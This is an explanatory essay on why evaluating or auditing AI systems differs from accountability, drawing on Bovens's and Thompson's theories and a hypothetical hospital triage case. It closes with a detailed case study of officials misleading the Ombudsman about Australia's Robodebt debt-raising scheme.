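# Why evaluating an AI system is not the same as holding anyone accountable for it

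## What evaluation and accountability are, and the problem of many hands

An evaluation of an artificial intelligence (AI) system tests or assesses how it behaves. Accountability is a relation between people or organisations in which one party has to explain and justify its conduct to another, and the other can question it, judge it and bring about consequences. The two terms often appear together because legislators, regulators and campaigners increasingly ask for evaluations in order to make companies answer for the harm their systems do. But a test can expose a fault that nobody has a duty to fix. An organisation may also have to answer for a system that nobody tested.

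Most of the theory comes from public administration, the study of how governments and their agencies work. Scholars in that field have studied ministers, civil servants and official disasters for decades. Writers on AI have borrowed two of their ideas in particular: a definition of accountability, and a puzzle about responsibility in large organisations called the "problem of many hands".

### What an evaluation produces

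Anyone can evaluate an AI system, including the company that built it, a customer, a university or a newspaper. The result is a finding about the system, such as an error rate or a list of inputs that made it misbehave.

An audit is an evaluation against a stated standard or question, usually by someone who neither built nor runs the system. The practice draws partly on older research on discrimination. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, describes how researchers sent pairs of testers, alike in nearly everything except, say, ethnicity, to the same landlord and compared how they were treated. In 2014 Sandvig and colleagues proposed auditing algorithms similarly, either by reading the code or by having real or simulated users try the system and recording what it does. A decade later Ojewale and colleagues interviewed experts, reviewed 435 auditing tools and divided the work into seven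 stages. The auditor finds a system and a possible harm to examine, decides which norms apply, gathers data through whatever access the operator provides, gathers more from outside, analyses performance, communicates the results and finally advocates for change. Kun matches the last two stages to the sanctions that accountability requires, which seems generous, because an auditor who advocates is informing an audience and hoping that someone in it has the power to act.

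An incident report is a notice, voluntary or compulsory, that a system caused harm or nearly did. Unlike an evaluation, which starts with a test, it starts with an event in the world, and it may contain only a time, a place and a first guess at the cause.

All of these yield information about a system. Suppose a hospital's emergency department uses software for triage, the sorting of arriving patients by urgency. A university team tests the software on the records of 200 past patients who turned out to have had heart attacks. The team decides beforehand that the software passes if it does no worse than the nurses did at the time. The nurses had put 8 of the 200 (4%) in the lowest urgency class. The software puts 30 (15%) there, so it fails. This result is important information about the software, but it does not by itself require anyone to act.

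### Bovens's definition

The word "accountability" comes from bookkeeping. In 1085 William I ordered the property holders of England to give a count of what they owned, and royal agents recorded it in the Domesday Books. The ruler was then calling his subjects to account, whereas today it is mostly citizens who call the authorities to account. The word has also gained positive connotations that politicians like. *Two Concepts of Accountability* (Bovens, 2010) cites a survey of bills in the US Congress between 2001 and 2006. In each two-year term, between 50 and 70 bills had "accountability" in the title, and most of those hardly used the word again.

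Bovens deals with this confusion by separating two concepts of accountability. The first is a virtue, a willingness to act openly, fairly and responsively. Its standards vary with role, period and politics, so people can argue indefinitely about whether an organisation has it. The second is a mechanism, an arrangement through which somebody can call an actor to account after the fact. An outsider can check whether such an arrangement exists. A software company that describes itself as accountable is normally claiming the virtue, which, unlike the mechanism, does not oblige it to answer to anybody.

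*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007), which tried to work out whether the European Union had enough accountability, defines the mechanism as "a relationship between an actor and a forum". The actor is the person or organisation that gives the account. The forum is the person or body to which the actor owes it, such as a superior, a minister, a journalist, a parliament, a court or an audit office. Account-giving has three stages, which Bovens calls informing, debating and judging. The actor tells the forum what it did and, when something has gone wrong, explains and justifies it. The forum questions the actor about whether the information is adequate and the conduct legitimate. Then the forum reaches a verdict, favourable or not, and consequences may follow.

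Bovens splits the definition into seven conditions, and a relationship has to meet all of them. Here they are, added one at a time to the case of the triage software:

1. There is a relationship between an actor and a forum. So far the university team has published its result to the world at large, which gives it readers but no forum. Suppose now that the country has an inspectorate with charge of hospitals, and the team sends the result there. The inspectorate writes to the hospital. The hospital throws the letter away.
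2. The actor has an obligation. A statute gives hospitals thirty days to answer the inspectorate. The hospital complies by sending the sales brochure for the software.
3. The obligation is to explain and justify. A brochure is promotion, so the inspectorate insists on reasons. The hospital gets help from the software company and sends twelve pages on why the program gives so little weight to nausea and jaw pain.
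4. What the actor explains is its own conduct. Those twelve pages account for the behaviour of the software. The hospital now has to account for what its own people did: who chose the product, what testing they asked for, how managers responded when nurses complained about it in March.
5. The forum can ask questions. The hospital writes that managers "reviewed" the complaints. An inspector asks which managers, and wants to see the minutes. Without this power the hospital's letter would be the last word.
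6. The forum can pass judgement. The inspectorate concludes that the hospital should have tried the software on its own past patients before letting it rank new ones, and publishes that conclusion.
7. The actor may face consequences. The inspectorate can fine the hospital, or ask the health ministry to close the emergency department.

At the seventh step, the hospital is accountable for its use of the software. Only its relations with other bodies have changed since the start, and the university's test is still the same. The fourth condition is probably the easiest to miss with AI, because a thorough explanation of a model's errors feels like an answer even when it doesn't mention any decision that anyone made.

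The inspectorate could instead have ordered the hospital to switch the software off on the day the result came out, which may well have been safer. In Bovens's terms, that would have been control, which is broader than accountability because an order can take effect without anyone explaining or justifying anything.

### Whether there must be a sanction

Scholars disagree about the seventh condition. Some think that reporting, justifying and debating are enough, with or without a verdict. Bovens thinks that some sanction has to be possible, though the forum need never impose one. That possibility distinguishes a real account from the "non-committal provision of information". A power that the forum never uses can still affect what actors do, because those who expect a bad verdict often change their policies in advance. And if the definition required actual punishment, an organisation that always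 behaved well could never count as accountable.

Transparency falls short of accountability at an earlier point. Published data and freedom-of-information laws give forums information they can use, and Bovens regards them as very important prerequisites. But publication does not guarantee that any particular forum will scrutinise the information. The university team's article was fully transparent, and the hospital was still free to ignore it.

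He also prefers the word "consequences" to "sanctions", partly because forums can reward as well as punish, and partly because some have no formal power to punish. In many countries ombudsmen, who investigate complaints against public bodies, lack this power but often obtain redress for the person who complained. Many audit offices lack it too. They expose waste and recommend improvements, and parliament then presses the minister, who presses the heads of the agency. Bovens calls this diagonal accountability, in which the forum has no direct authority over the actor but reports to somebody who does. So the body that judges can be different from the body that punishes. If the hospital inspectorate lost its power to fine, the seventh condition would still hold as long as its findings reached a minister who could act on them.

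Consequences in this sense range from fines and criminal penalties to calls for a minister's resignation and the unpleasantness of explaining oneself on television. Bovens gives the example of Edith Cresson, a European commissioner whose public image and career collapsed amid publicity over allegations of nepotism and corruption.

In *Mapping accountability* (2013), Staffan Lindberg argues that the whole approach was a mistake. He counted well over 100 subtypes and usages of "accountability" in the literature, and he cites Bovens and the "Utrecht School" as a recent example of the confusion. He says political science already had a workable definition, in which someone gives an agent decision-making power and needs ways to hold the agent to account for its use and to impose sanctions. In his view, calling this a social relation between an actor and a forum is "reinventing the wheel" and blurs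 the line between accountability and other ways of limiting power. He also says Bovens misreads "sanction" as punishment alone, when the English word is broader.

Lindberg sets out his own five conditions for accountability: an agent who gives an account, a domain that the account concerns, a principal who receives it, the principal's right to make the agent provide information and justify decisions, and the principal's right to sanction an agent who fails to do so. That last right covers only the failure to answer. A right to punish bad decisions gives the principal more leverage, but accountability doesn't require it. His example is again the ombudsman, who typically cannot punish an office for its decisions but can go to court when the office withholds information. Smulovitz and Peruzzotti's notion of "societal accountability" drops even the right to sanction a failure to answer, so decision-makers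 answer only as much as they want to.

The two definitions agree in most cases. They differ over, for instance, an inspectorate that can fine a hospital for staying silent but can do nothing about bad software. Lindberg would already call this accountability, while Bovens would do so only if the verdict could have some consequence, even just a minister's displeasure. Lindberg's account also begins with the principal transferring power to the agent, which fits voters and their representatives better than it fits a court and a private company. Bovens points out that courts and professional bodies judge people to whom they never delegated anything. Since no regulator gave AI companies their power, Bovens's looser account of the relationship seems more useful here.

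Still, Lindberg's complaint about looseness has some merit. If a bad headline can count as a consequence, the seventh condition is very easy to meet, and we must rely mostly on the second condition, the obligation, to distinguish accountability from embarrassment. But Bovens is loose about the obligation too, since he allows it to be informal or even self-imposed, and mentions voluntary audits. This is hard to reconcile with his requirement that the actor not be free to give whatever account it likes, because a company that can cancel its voluntary audit when the results look bad is close to having that freedom.

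### Many eyes

Bovens distinguishes at least five kinds of forum. Political forums are voters, parliaments, ministers and parties, and increasingly the media. Legal forums are the courts, whose detailed standards make legal accountability the least ambiguous kind. Administrative forums include inspectorates, ombudsmen and audit offices. Professional forums are bodies of peers, such as the disciplinary tribunals that judge doctors. Social forums are interest groups, clients and the public. Bovens is not sure that these always amount to accountability in his sense, because they often have no means of passing judgement or imposing consequences, and it can be unclear who belongs to them.

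All five forums could examine the triage software. A parliamentary committee asks why the hospital spent public money on it. A court hearing a family's claim asks whether the hospital breached a duty to one patient. The audit office looks at value for money and finds that waiting times fell by a fifth. A medical tribunal considers whether a doctor who trusted the ranking met the standards of the profession, and a patients' association asks why nobody told patients that a program was ranking them. Each forum wants different information and applies its own criteria, so one may praise the hospital for a purchase that another condemns. This is the problem of many eyes. It can burden the actor, and Bovens notes that agencies and public managers increasingly report an excess of accountability. It can also help the actor, since a hospital criticized by one forum can cite a more favorable verdict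 from another.

### Many hands

The opposite difficulty for forums is that there are too many possible actors. Dennis Thompson called this "the problem of many hands" in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), and the name stuck. In a later version of the essay, *The Problem of Many Hands* (2004), he writes that so many officials contribute in so many ways to what a government does that it is "difficult even in principle" to identify who is morally responsible for the result.

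The hospital case involves more people than it first seemed to. One company, the developer, built the underlying model. A second company, the vendor, turned the model into a triage product and sold it. The hospital is the deployer, the organisation that uses the product on people. An engineer at the vendor chose the cut-off between "urgent" and "can wait". At the hospital, a purchasing committee picked the product, the medical director signed the contract, and an IT manager switched off a button that let nurses override the ranking, because the button slowed the system down. One night a nurse followed the ranking and a patient died in the waiting room. Some of these people have since left. Bovens describes how organisations come to act in this way as an interplay of "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions".

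*Responsibility for Failures of Government* (Thompson, 2014) defines responsibility as having contributed to an outcome, and accountability as having to answer for it or face sanctions. Thompson wants accountability to follow responsibility, because the threat of being held accountable will not make people behave better if they have to answer for things they could not reasonably think were their doing.

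Thompson thinks individuals in large organisations are responsible far more often than they admit, and that the problem of many hands looks worse than it is because people accept bad excuses. An individual is responsible for an outcome when two criteria are met. The causal criterion is that the person's act or omission was a cause of the outcome. The volitional criterion is that the person did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. *Designing Responsibility* (Thompson, 2017) discusses the excuses that go with each criterion.

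The ordinary test of causation is whether the outcome would have happened without what the person did. Passing this test makes someone one causal factor among many. Singling them out as an important cause also requires a judgement about what we expect from someone in their position. Thompson gives the example of an oil executive whose failings may have contributed less to a spill than those of the crew on the rig. If the executive's failings were a dereliction of duty, it may still be right to cite them as one of the main causes.

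People can try to get round this test by saying "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have," which is often true in an organisation. Suppose the hospital's purchasing committee voted five to nil to buy the software, when three votes would have been enough. Each member can correctly say that the hospital would have bought it without their vote. But if the excuse works for one member, it works for all five, and then no member caused the purchase. Thompson therefore adjusts the criterion, borrowing from the legal philosophers Hart and Honoré. An act also counts as a cause if it would have been necessary had no other sufficient act been present. Without the two surplus votes, each of the other three is necessary, and any member's vote could be one of those three, so all five members count as causes.

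The next excuse is ignorance. The medical director did not know that the program would overlook patients whose only symptoms were nausea and an aching jaw. Thompson accepts ignorance as an excuse only when it is neither deliberate nor negligent. The director is still responsible because she should have known that mistakes of this kind were probable, even if she did not foresee this one. Any competent official can foresee that untried software will make some errors on new patients.

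Officials may also plead compulsion, but "I had no choice" is rarely literally true. The hospital was short of nurses and had to speed up triage somehow, much as Aristotle's sea captain in a storm had to throw the cargo overboard or lose the ship. Officials in that position still chose among the options they were given. Thompson observes that US regulators may have had to accept riskier deep-water drilling, but they had the authority to demand safety spending to match the added risk. Likewise, the hospital could have had a nurse recheck everyone the program ranked lowest.

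It also helps to describe the outcome narrowly. Nobody in particular caused "the failure of triage at the hospital", but one person, or at most a handful, was responsible for not testing the software before use.

Braham and van Hees (2009) go further than Thompson. In *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, they reply to him directly and argue that "in principle" conclusions about shortfalls in individual responsibility are "too quick" and come mainly from the method behind them. They may be right, but even if every share of responsibility exists in principle, a forum still needs evidence, such as meeting minutes, of who holds each share.

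Thompson himself thinks that sanctioning each person in proportion to what they did wrong still leaves some of the harm unaccounted for, because the harm may be much larger than the sum of the individual wrongs. The engineer's cut-off, the committee's haste and the missing button were each fairly ordinary lapses, but together they caused a death.

### Whom the forum can call

A forum faced with many hands has to call somebody. Bovens describes four strategies, and each has a cost.

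Under the corporate strategy, the forum treats the organisation as a single actor. Courts and regulators often do this because they then don't have to work out which official did what, and because the organisation usually has the most money for compensation and the most power to reform itself. The law sometimes prevents this, as most European countries give public bodies immunity from criminal prosecution. Thompson objects to holding only the organisation responsible, because then either all of its members are equally to blame or none is. Individuals also end up bearing the cost of penalties on the organisation. A fine on the hospital, for example, might come out of the budget that pays the nurses who complained.

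Under the hierarchical strategy, the minister or director answers to the outside world for everything and then questions subordinates in private. Most public organisations officially use this strategy, and the British convention of ministerial responsibility is a well-known example. The blame may have little to do with what the person at the top did, and it is often slight. As Thompson remarks, a leader who "takes responsibility" typically suffers few consequences, and the search for other responsible people often stops there.

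Under the collective strategy, the forum can hold any member of an organization answerable for the conduct of the whole organization. This is quick but usually unjust. Bovens illustrates it with the frauds at Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, where a director ordered secret accounts, a head of finance condoned them and a junior statistician only processed data. No sensible forum would treat these people alike. The strategy suits small bodies that decide everything together, such as some cabinets.

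The remaining strategy is the individual one, in which each person answers for his or her own contribution, as in medical tribunals. Bovens considers it by far the most morally adequate strategy. It is also the most laborious, because the forum has to reconstruct each person's contribution, which is hardest to see from outside. And it does not cover Thompson's remainder, the part of the harm that exceeds anyone's personal share.

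Thompson proposes assigning responsibility for structural defects in advance. After a failure, an independent inquiry should separate individual errors from structural defects. The organisation should then appoint particular people as overseers to monitor the structure and change it or recommend changes. If the organisation fails again, the cause may still be many hands, but everyone will know whose job it was to watch for that. He acknowledges the irony that this creates more hands, "but with more precisely defined responsibilities".

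Thompson's cautionary example is the commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001 and declined to assign individual blame. One of its co-chairs later explained that a list of bad actors would have "blown the commission apart". Thompson understands the politics but thinks the commission gave up too much. It reported that "information was not shared", but that sentence doesn't identify who should have shared it, which readers need to know even if they only want to redesign the offices concerned and not to punish anyone.

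At the hospital, the remedy would be to make a named physician responsible for re-testing the triage software every three months, with access to its records and authority to suspend it. If she skipped the tests, she would answer for that, whatever the engineer and the committee did, so a person would be accountable as well as an organisation. The remedy is hard to apply. Thompson requires overseers to be both independent and knowledgeable, but he admits that these requirements conflict, because the people who know an organisation best have often learned about it from friends inside. The post also needs real power, because a physician who could only write memos about the software would mainly be someone to blame. Thompson notes that in past failures, those who knew about a defect often could not fix it.

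### What computers add

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to accountability in a society that relies on computers. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which she co-wrote, examines how the same barriers apply to machine learning, software that derives its behaviour from data.

The first barrier is again the problem of many hands, which arises at several levels. No one person at a software company is in charge of all the decisions, separate teams write separate parts, programs depend on other programs, and the hardware may also be at fault. Machine learning adds a long sequence of choices, often made by different groups, about data, the type of model and how to measure success. In addition, one company may train a model for general use that others adapt to particular purposes. If the model does harm in one of these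 specialized uses, the blame could lie with the company that trained it, for failing to state its limits, or with the company that adapted it, for ignoring them.

The second barrier to accountability is "bugs." Programmers have long treated some errors as inevitable and nobody's fault. Cooper and colleagues argue that machine learning makes this view more plausible, because a statistical system will certainly be wrong some of the time. They imagine a program for detecting skin cancer that scored 94% accuracy in testing. When it misses a cancer, the developers can reply that they always expected some misses. An evaluation can therefore give them an excuse. The more accurately it measured the error rate, the easier it becomes to present each victim as part of the expected 6%. The developers and their customers still need to explain why they thought 6% was acceptable and what they did to catch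 those cases.

The third barrier is the computer as scapegoat. People blame the machine, especially when it does a job that a responsible human used to do. Nissenbaum compared this to blaming the bullet in a shooting. The bullet helped cause the harm, but it intended nothing and cannot bear moral blame. Cooper and colleagues dislike the popular phrase "accountable algorithms" for the same reason. The fourth barrier is ownership without liability. Software companies keep the rights to their products but disclaim responsibility for them, notably in the terms of service that customers click through.

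These barriers matter more if a bad test result obliges nobody to act. Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2022) argue in *A relationship and not a thing* that audits are critically important for drawing attention to a bad system, but "they do not by themselves enact a legal obligation" strong enough to force a change in it. Even after audits that made headlines, they write, the outcome depended on what companies chose to do, out of goodwill or to keep the public's trust. In one of their examples, German journalists tested software that scored job applicants' personalities from interview videos, and found that adding a bookcase to the background changed the scores significantly. A rejected applicant might not know that a program had been involved, and would need the model, its data and an expert to show that it was faulty.

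The developer usually controls that evidence. Metcalf and colleagues also point out that a company can have a legal incentive not to look for dangers, because courts may hold it liable for those it knew about or could have foreseen. Such ignorance excuses nobody under Thompson's criteria, but in practice it leaves the forum with very little evidence to examine.

Metcalf and colleagues agree with Bovens so far, but they think accountability needs a third party besides his actor and forum, because a regulator that depends on developers to define and measure the effects of their own systems will drift towards the developers' view. The forum must also answer to someone, and they propose the public, acting mainly through the courts. Their model is United States environmental law, under which a developer has to assess the environmental impact of certain large projects before getting a permit, and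 citizens whom the decision harms can sue the agency that accepted a poor assessment. They would like something similar for algorithms, with assessments that go to a public agency and that outsiders can read and contest.

This shows a real gap in the seven conditions. The hospital's inspectorate could have every power on the list and still never ask a difficult question in years of friendly meetings, and Bovens would have to count the hospital as accountable. It is less certain whether the courts can fill the gap, and Metcalf and colleagues' own evidence is discouraging. US federal courts hear only plaintiffs with an injury that is "concrete and particularized", and a slightly higher risk spread over a million people rarely qualifies. When Black and LGBTQ+ video makers sued over YouTube's filtering of their work, the courts dismissed both cases without examining how the filters worked.

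### Four questions

Bovens maps any particular arrangement by asking to whom the actor owes an account, who the actor is, what the account is about, and why the actor feels compelled to give it. Cooper and colleagues ask who is accountable, for what, to whom and under which circumstances. For sorting out what an evaluation, an audit or an incident report led to, the first three questions serve as they stand. The fourth is more useful if it asks about consequences, because a company may feel compelled to answer for all sorts of reasons, and a forum with nothing behind it can do little when the feeling passes. In the case of the triage software, the questions and their answers are these:

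- Who had to answer? The hospital, and later the physician who oversees the software.
- To whom? The inspectorate.
- For what? For putting the software to use without trying it on the hospital's own past patients, and for what managers did about the nurses' complaints.
- What could follow? A fine, or the closure of the emergency department.

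## Robodebt: an official review that was misled and then cited in the scheme's defence

Under a scheme popularly known as Robodebt, the Australian government pursued people from 2015 to 2019 for welfare payments it thought they should not have received. Many of the debts did not exist. Like the hospital with its triage software, the department that ran the scheme had to answer to an outside body with the power to ask questions, in this case the Commonwealth Ombudsman. When the Ombudsman questioned the department in early 2017, officials misled it. The government then used the Ombudsman's report to defend the scheme, which ran for more than two more years.

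Robodebt's software followed simple rules that officials had written and used no machine learning, though the name suggests artificial intelligence. Two departments shared responsibility for the scheme. The Department of Social Services handled welfare policy and law. The Department of Human Services paid benefits through an agency called Centrelink and ran the scheme, whose official name for most of this period was the Online Compliance Intervention.

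### How the software made false debts

*Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017), a report by the then acting Ombudsman, Richard Glenn, set out how the software worked. Human Services sent the tax office the names, birth dates and addresses of people who had received benefits, and got back the annual pay their employers had reported. The software compared this with what each person had declared to Centrelink. It ignored harmless mismatches, such as a missing "Pty Ltd" in a company name. If a real gap remained, it sent a letter giving the person 21 days to go online and confirm or correct the figure. If the person did nothing, or accepted the annual total, the software spread the total evenly over the period of employment, recalculated the benefit for each fortnight and issued a bill.

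The scheme's error was this even spreading, known as income averaging. Suppose a casual worker has one employer all year but works in only 13 of the 26 fortnights. She earns A$2,000 in each of those, or A$26,000 for the year. In the other 13 she claims a benefit and truthfully reports no income. Under Australian law, entitlement depends on income in each fortnight, so she is entitled to every payment she gets. The software divides A$26,000 by 26 and credits her with A$1,000 in every fortnight, including the 13 in which she earned nothing. It therefore treats her as having hidden A$13,000.

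Suppose her benefit is A$500 a fortnight and shrinks by 50 cents for each dollar she earns above A$100. (These figures are invented, and the real test is more complicated.) An income of A$1,000 would reduce the benefit by A$450, so the software calculates a debt of 13 times A$450, or A$5,850, although she owes nothing. The scheme could add a ten per cent recovery fee, which brings the bill to A$6,435.

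A recipient might not notice the problem even if she checked, because the annual total in the letter is correct. Glenn describes a Mr S, a casual security guard who said he had claimed benefits only when he had no work. He confirmed the total online and received a bill for A$3,777.43, which Centrelink reduced to zero after he supplied more detail. A Ms H had left a job in November 2010 when she moved, but the tax data showed her working there for the whole financial year, and she was billed A$5,874.53. Centrelink told her to get payslips from the business, which had since changed hands several times, and a debt collector demanded the money before officials accepted that she owed nothing.

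Human Services had averaged income before, but rarely. Under the older procedure, staff looked into about 20,000 of the most suspicious cases a year and used their legal powers to get payroll records from employers. They could average only after trying "every possible means" of finding the real figures. The department's guidelines warned that averaging over 12 months would give wrong results for people who had worked only part of the year. The new scheme dropped the requests to employers and left recipients to find the evidence. Human Services expected it to handle about 783,000 cases in 2016–17, roughly forty times as many.

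### The legal advice of 2014

In December 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at Social Services advised that the legislation would not support averaging annual tax data to work out fortnightly entitlements. In a February 2015 brief, Human Services told Scott Morrison, the minister for social services, that Social Services thought the law would have to change. Morrison authorised further work on the plan. On 25 March 2015 a cabinet committee approved a version of the plan with no mention of averaging or the legal obstacle.

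The fullest account of these events is the National Anti-Corruption Commission's report *Operation Myrtleford* (2026). It found that Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, had told two Social Services officials that the scheme would not use averaging, although he knew that averaging would be central to it. Some of the people who later had to explain the scheme to the Ombudsman had therefore been misinformed about it themselves at the start.

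### What the Ombudsman asked for

By January 2017 the Ombudsman's office was receiving 1,563 approaches a month about Centrelink, up from 835 the previous July. Louise Macleod, a senior official in the office, later testified that a jump in complaints had prompted the investigation, according to InDaily's *Surge in Centrelink robodebt complaints a ‘red flag’ for watchdog* (2023). The two departments now had to answer to the Ombudsman for how the scheme treated people. Like many of the ombudsmen Bovens discusses, the Ombudsman could publish a verdict and recommend changes but could not punish anyone.

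On Sunday 15 January, Human Services told Social Services that averaging was in use after all, as a "last resort". Social Services was due to meet the Ombudsman's staff the next day. Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary of Social Services, later said this had surprised her. She had a colleague seek new legal advice. The lawyer, Anne Pulford, recalled hearing that the department needed some legal justification for the practice. On 24 January she replied that averaging as a last resort was lawful, but said she was advising "on a general basis", without details of the data or the period involved. A royal commission, a public inquiry with power to summon witnesses, later found her advice incorrect and said that pressure had influenced it.

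Social Services now had two pieces of advice that seemed to conflict. On 19 February, Macleod asked it for copies of any legal advice on averaging, "either in the past or in the context of" the scheme. An official in the department proposed sending only the new advice. Pulford, who had written it, found the 2014 advice and told him the request covered both. He disagreed, arguing that the Ombudsman really wanted to know about averaging as a last resort. Pulford's manager backed her, and by the morning of 23 February the official had drafted a reply with both attached.

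That afternoon an assistant sent Wilson a version of the reply with only the 2017 advice. Wilson answered, "Thanks – fine to go," and the reply went to the Ombudsman eleven minutes later. The covering note described the attachment as legal advice "within scope of your request", so it gave Macleod no reason to suspect that anything was missing.

Macleod found out anyway from Morrison's 2015 brief, which Human Services had earlier given her office. On page 10 she read that Social Services had thought the law needed changing. On 24 February she quoted the passage to the department and asked for the advice behind it. On 1 March Social Services sent the 2014 advice and stated that Human Services had since "made adjustments" to meet the legal concerns, and that the lawyers in 2014 had considered a different proposal. The National Anti-Corruption Commission concluded that Wilson, who approved these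 statements, knew they were misleading.

The department withheld the advice for six days and then gave a false account of why it no longer mattered. The false account probably did more damage, because it gave investigators a reason to stop looking, while a missing document can still turn up in another file, as this one nearly did. The Royal Commission also found that Social Services had held back the instructions given to the lawyers in 2014, which would have allowed Macleod to compare the proposal the lawyers had considered with the scheme Human Services was running.

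Meanwhile, Human Services was trying to shape the report itself. On 30 January the Ombudsman's office had sent it an outline for comment. One official emailed colleagues that this was "a great opportunity to effectively co-write the report", since the investigators were short of time and could "copy and paste" any wording the department offered. Another wanted to "take out problem areas", especially the sections on accuracy and fairness, and objected even to words like "improve" because they implied that something was wrong. Investigators ordinarily show a draft to the agency under investigation, and doing so catches mistakes. The emails show what the department hoped to achieve, but not how much of its wording the Ombudsman used.

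### A verdict that left out the law

Glenn's report came out on 10 April 2017. He found the letters unclear and the website confusing, and thought it unfair to expect people to produce payslips from six or seven years earlier. He thanked Human Services for its cooperation and made eight recommendations, including a clearer explanation of averaging and an evaluation of the scheme before it expanded.

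On the central complaint, though, he was reassuring, writing that he was satisfied that the debts were "accurate, based on the information which is available to DHS at the time" (DHS is Human Services). By this test even the A$5,850 bill in the example above is accurate, since the department had only an annual total and the software divided it correctly. Glenn had checked the calculation against the department's data and rules. Whether those rules complied with the law was a separate question, and his own appendix gave reason to doubt that they did. It explained that income is assessed for each fortnight under the law, while tax data normally gives one figure for the year. He also reported that Human Services had never modelled how many debts averaging would inflate.

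Glenn's staff had doubts about the law. According to The New Daily (2023), a draft of the report included questions about the scheme's legality that were missing from the final version. Glenn told the Royal Commission that he should have referred the matter to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviews government decisions. When Macleod was shown emails that her office had never received, she said Human Services had not been "participating in good faith" (The New Daily, 2023).

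On 8 March 2017, a month before Glenn published, tribunal member Terry Carney ruled that an averaged figure could justify asking someone questions but could not establish a debt. The department's lawyers recommended against appealing. By mid-April officials were compiling a list of ten cases in which the tribunal had set aside debts under the scheme. One official had warned colleagues that not contesting such a decision would "open up Pandora's box". But by accepting each decision, the department could correct one person's bill and keep sending the same kind of bill to everyone else. An appeal would have risked a ruling from a higher body that was harder to confine to one case.

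The coalition government of the day cited Glenn's report in the scheme's defence. His finding that the data matching was unchanged was true and convenient for the government, but he had also written that the department now investigated mismatches differently. The government went much further and claimed that the scheme had changed nothing in how officials assessed income or calculated debts. In the Department of Social Services transcript *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*, Bill Shorten quotes the Royal Commission's finding that this was a "constant misrepresentation".

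The Royal Commission, led by Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023. It judged that the Ombudsman's investigation "did more harm than good", as The Canberra Times reported, because it gave the scheme's supporters "a shield against criticism from advocacy groups, the media and political opponents". The commission said the silence and lack of clarity in the Ombudsman's report gave the scheme "a veneer of legitimacy". It also held that Glenn could have published the draft passage on legality even though he had taken no steps to have the question resolved.

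This last criticism seems right. Officials deceived the Ombudsman, but it had the 2014 advice by 1 March, almost six weeks before publication, and its staff were not convinced by what officials had told them. The Ombudsman could have written, without further evidence, that it could not establish whether averaging was lawful, and ministers would then have found the report much harder to cite. Even in 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission wrote in its summary of events that Glenn had found the scheme consistent with "legislative and policy requirements". He had used nearly those words, but about the rules for handling items such as leave pay and allowances.

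In an April 2019 follow-up, the Commonwealth Ombudsman (2019) announced that the departments had made "significant progress" on all of Glenn's recommendations. The letters had improved by then, but the debts were still unlawful, which showed how little the recommendations had to do with the main fault.

### Courts, money and the public service

In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, told the government that aspects of averaging did not comply with the law. The Federal Court found the scheme unlawful late that year, according to the Prime Minister of Australia's statement *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, which puts the number of victims above 500,000. The government stopped raising debts on averaged income alone, cancelled the existing ones and promised to return the money it had collected. Canberra Daily puts that amount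 at more than A$750 million, from almost 400,000 people. Former recipients brought class actions, which the government settled in 2020 and again in 2025.

A court could rule on the debts without finding out who had known what. That inquiry came only after the government changed in May 2022 and the new government set up the Royal Commission. According to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023), Holmes's preface describes "dishonesty and collusion" to conceal the scheme's lack of legal foundation. She was equally dismayed that neither the Ombudsman nor the tribunal had hindered the scheme.

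Public servants could also face a disciplinary inquiry by the Public Service Commissioner into breaches of their code of conduct. This was weakest against people who had left, because an official who has resigned cannot be demoted or dismissed, and most of these events were years old before anybody examined them. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended amending the law to make clear that the Commissioner could investigate former agency heads, and to allow a formal disciplinary declaration against former staff.

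### Six referrals and no prosecution

Holmes put her findings about six people in a sealed chapter, so as not to prejudice any future trial, and referred them to the National Anti-Corruption Commission. In April 2024 the commission decided to take no action. After complaints, the inspector who oversees the commission found that its head had mishandled a conflict of interest involving one of the six. Geoffrey Nettle, a former judge, then reconsidered the decision and ordered an investigation. Metcalf and colleagues argue that a forum must itself answer to somebody, and in this case the referrals would have ended in 2024 if the commission had not answered to an inspector.

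The investigators questioned the six and 33 other witnesses over 35 days of private hearings, and the agency published its report on 11 March 2026. The agency found that Withnell engaged in serious corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading Social Services officials in 2015, and that Wilson did so by intentionally misleading the Ombudsman in 2017. It referred nobody for prosecution, and it cleared the other four, including Morrison, who had since served as prime minister, and Kathryn Campbell, the former head of Human Services.

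The reason is how the agency got its evidence. Someone suspected of a crime can normally refuse to answer questions. An anti-corruption hearing can compel answers, but in return the law bars prosecutors from using them against the person who gave them. Without that bar, the government could use an inquiry to force a confession that the police had no power to force. Under section 113 of the agency's statute, what Wilson and Withnell told it is inadmissible in criminal proceedings against them.

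Their admissions there were crucial. Wilson accepted that she had probably removed the 2014 advice from the first reply. She also described conversations in 2015 and 2016 in which a colleague had asked whether they should warn the minister about the law. Withnell admitted that he had always known the proposal involved averaging and had worded it to appear that it did not. The agency said a court could still have heard their evidence to the Royal Commission, but it thought that without the later admissions a jury could reasonably suppose that somebody else had removed the advice, or that Wilson had believed the explanation she approved.

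The agency only had to be reasonably satisfied, on the balance of probabilities, while a criminal court needs proof beyond reasonable doubt. Nettle had noted that the most serious of the possible offences carried up to five years in prison. In Bovens's terms, compulsion made the informing stage much stronger but one of the possible consequences much weaker. That may have been a reasonable trade-off, since the alternative was probably two silent witnesses and no finding, but it left the forum that learned most about the deception with the least power to act on it.

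### Who could be made to answer

Bovens's four strategies for the problem of many hands hold the organisation, its head, all its members or each individual answerable, and all four can be applied to this case. The corporate strategy did the most for the victims, because the Commonwealth as a whole cancelled the debts and repaid the money. Taxpayers bore the cost, including the people the Commonwealth had wrongly billed.

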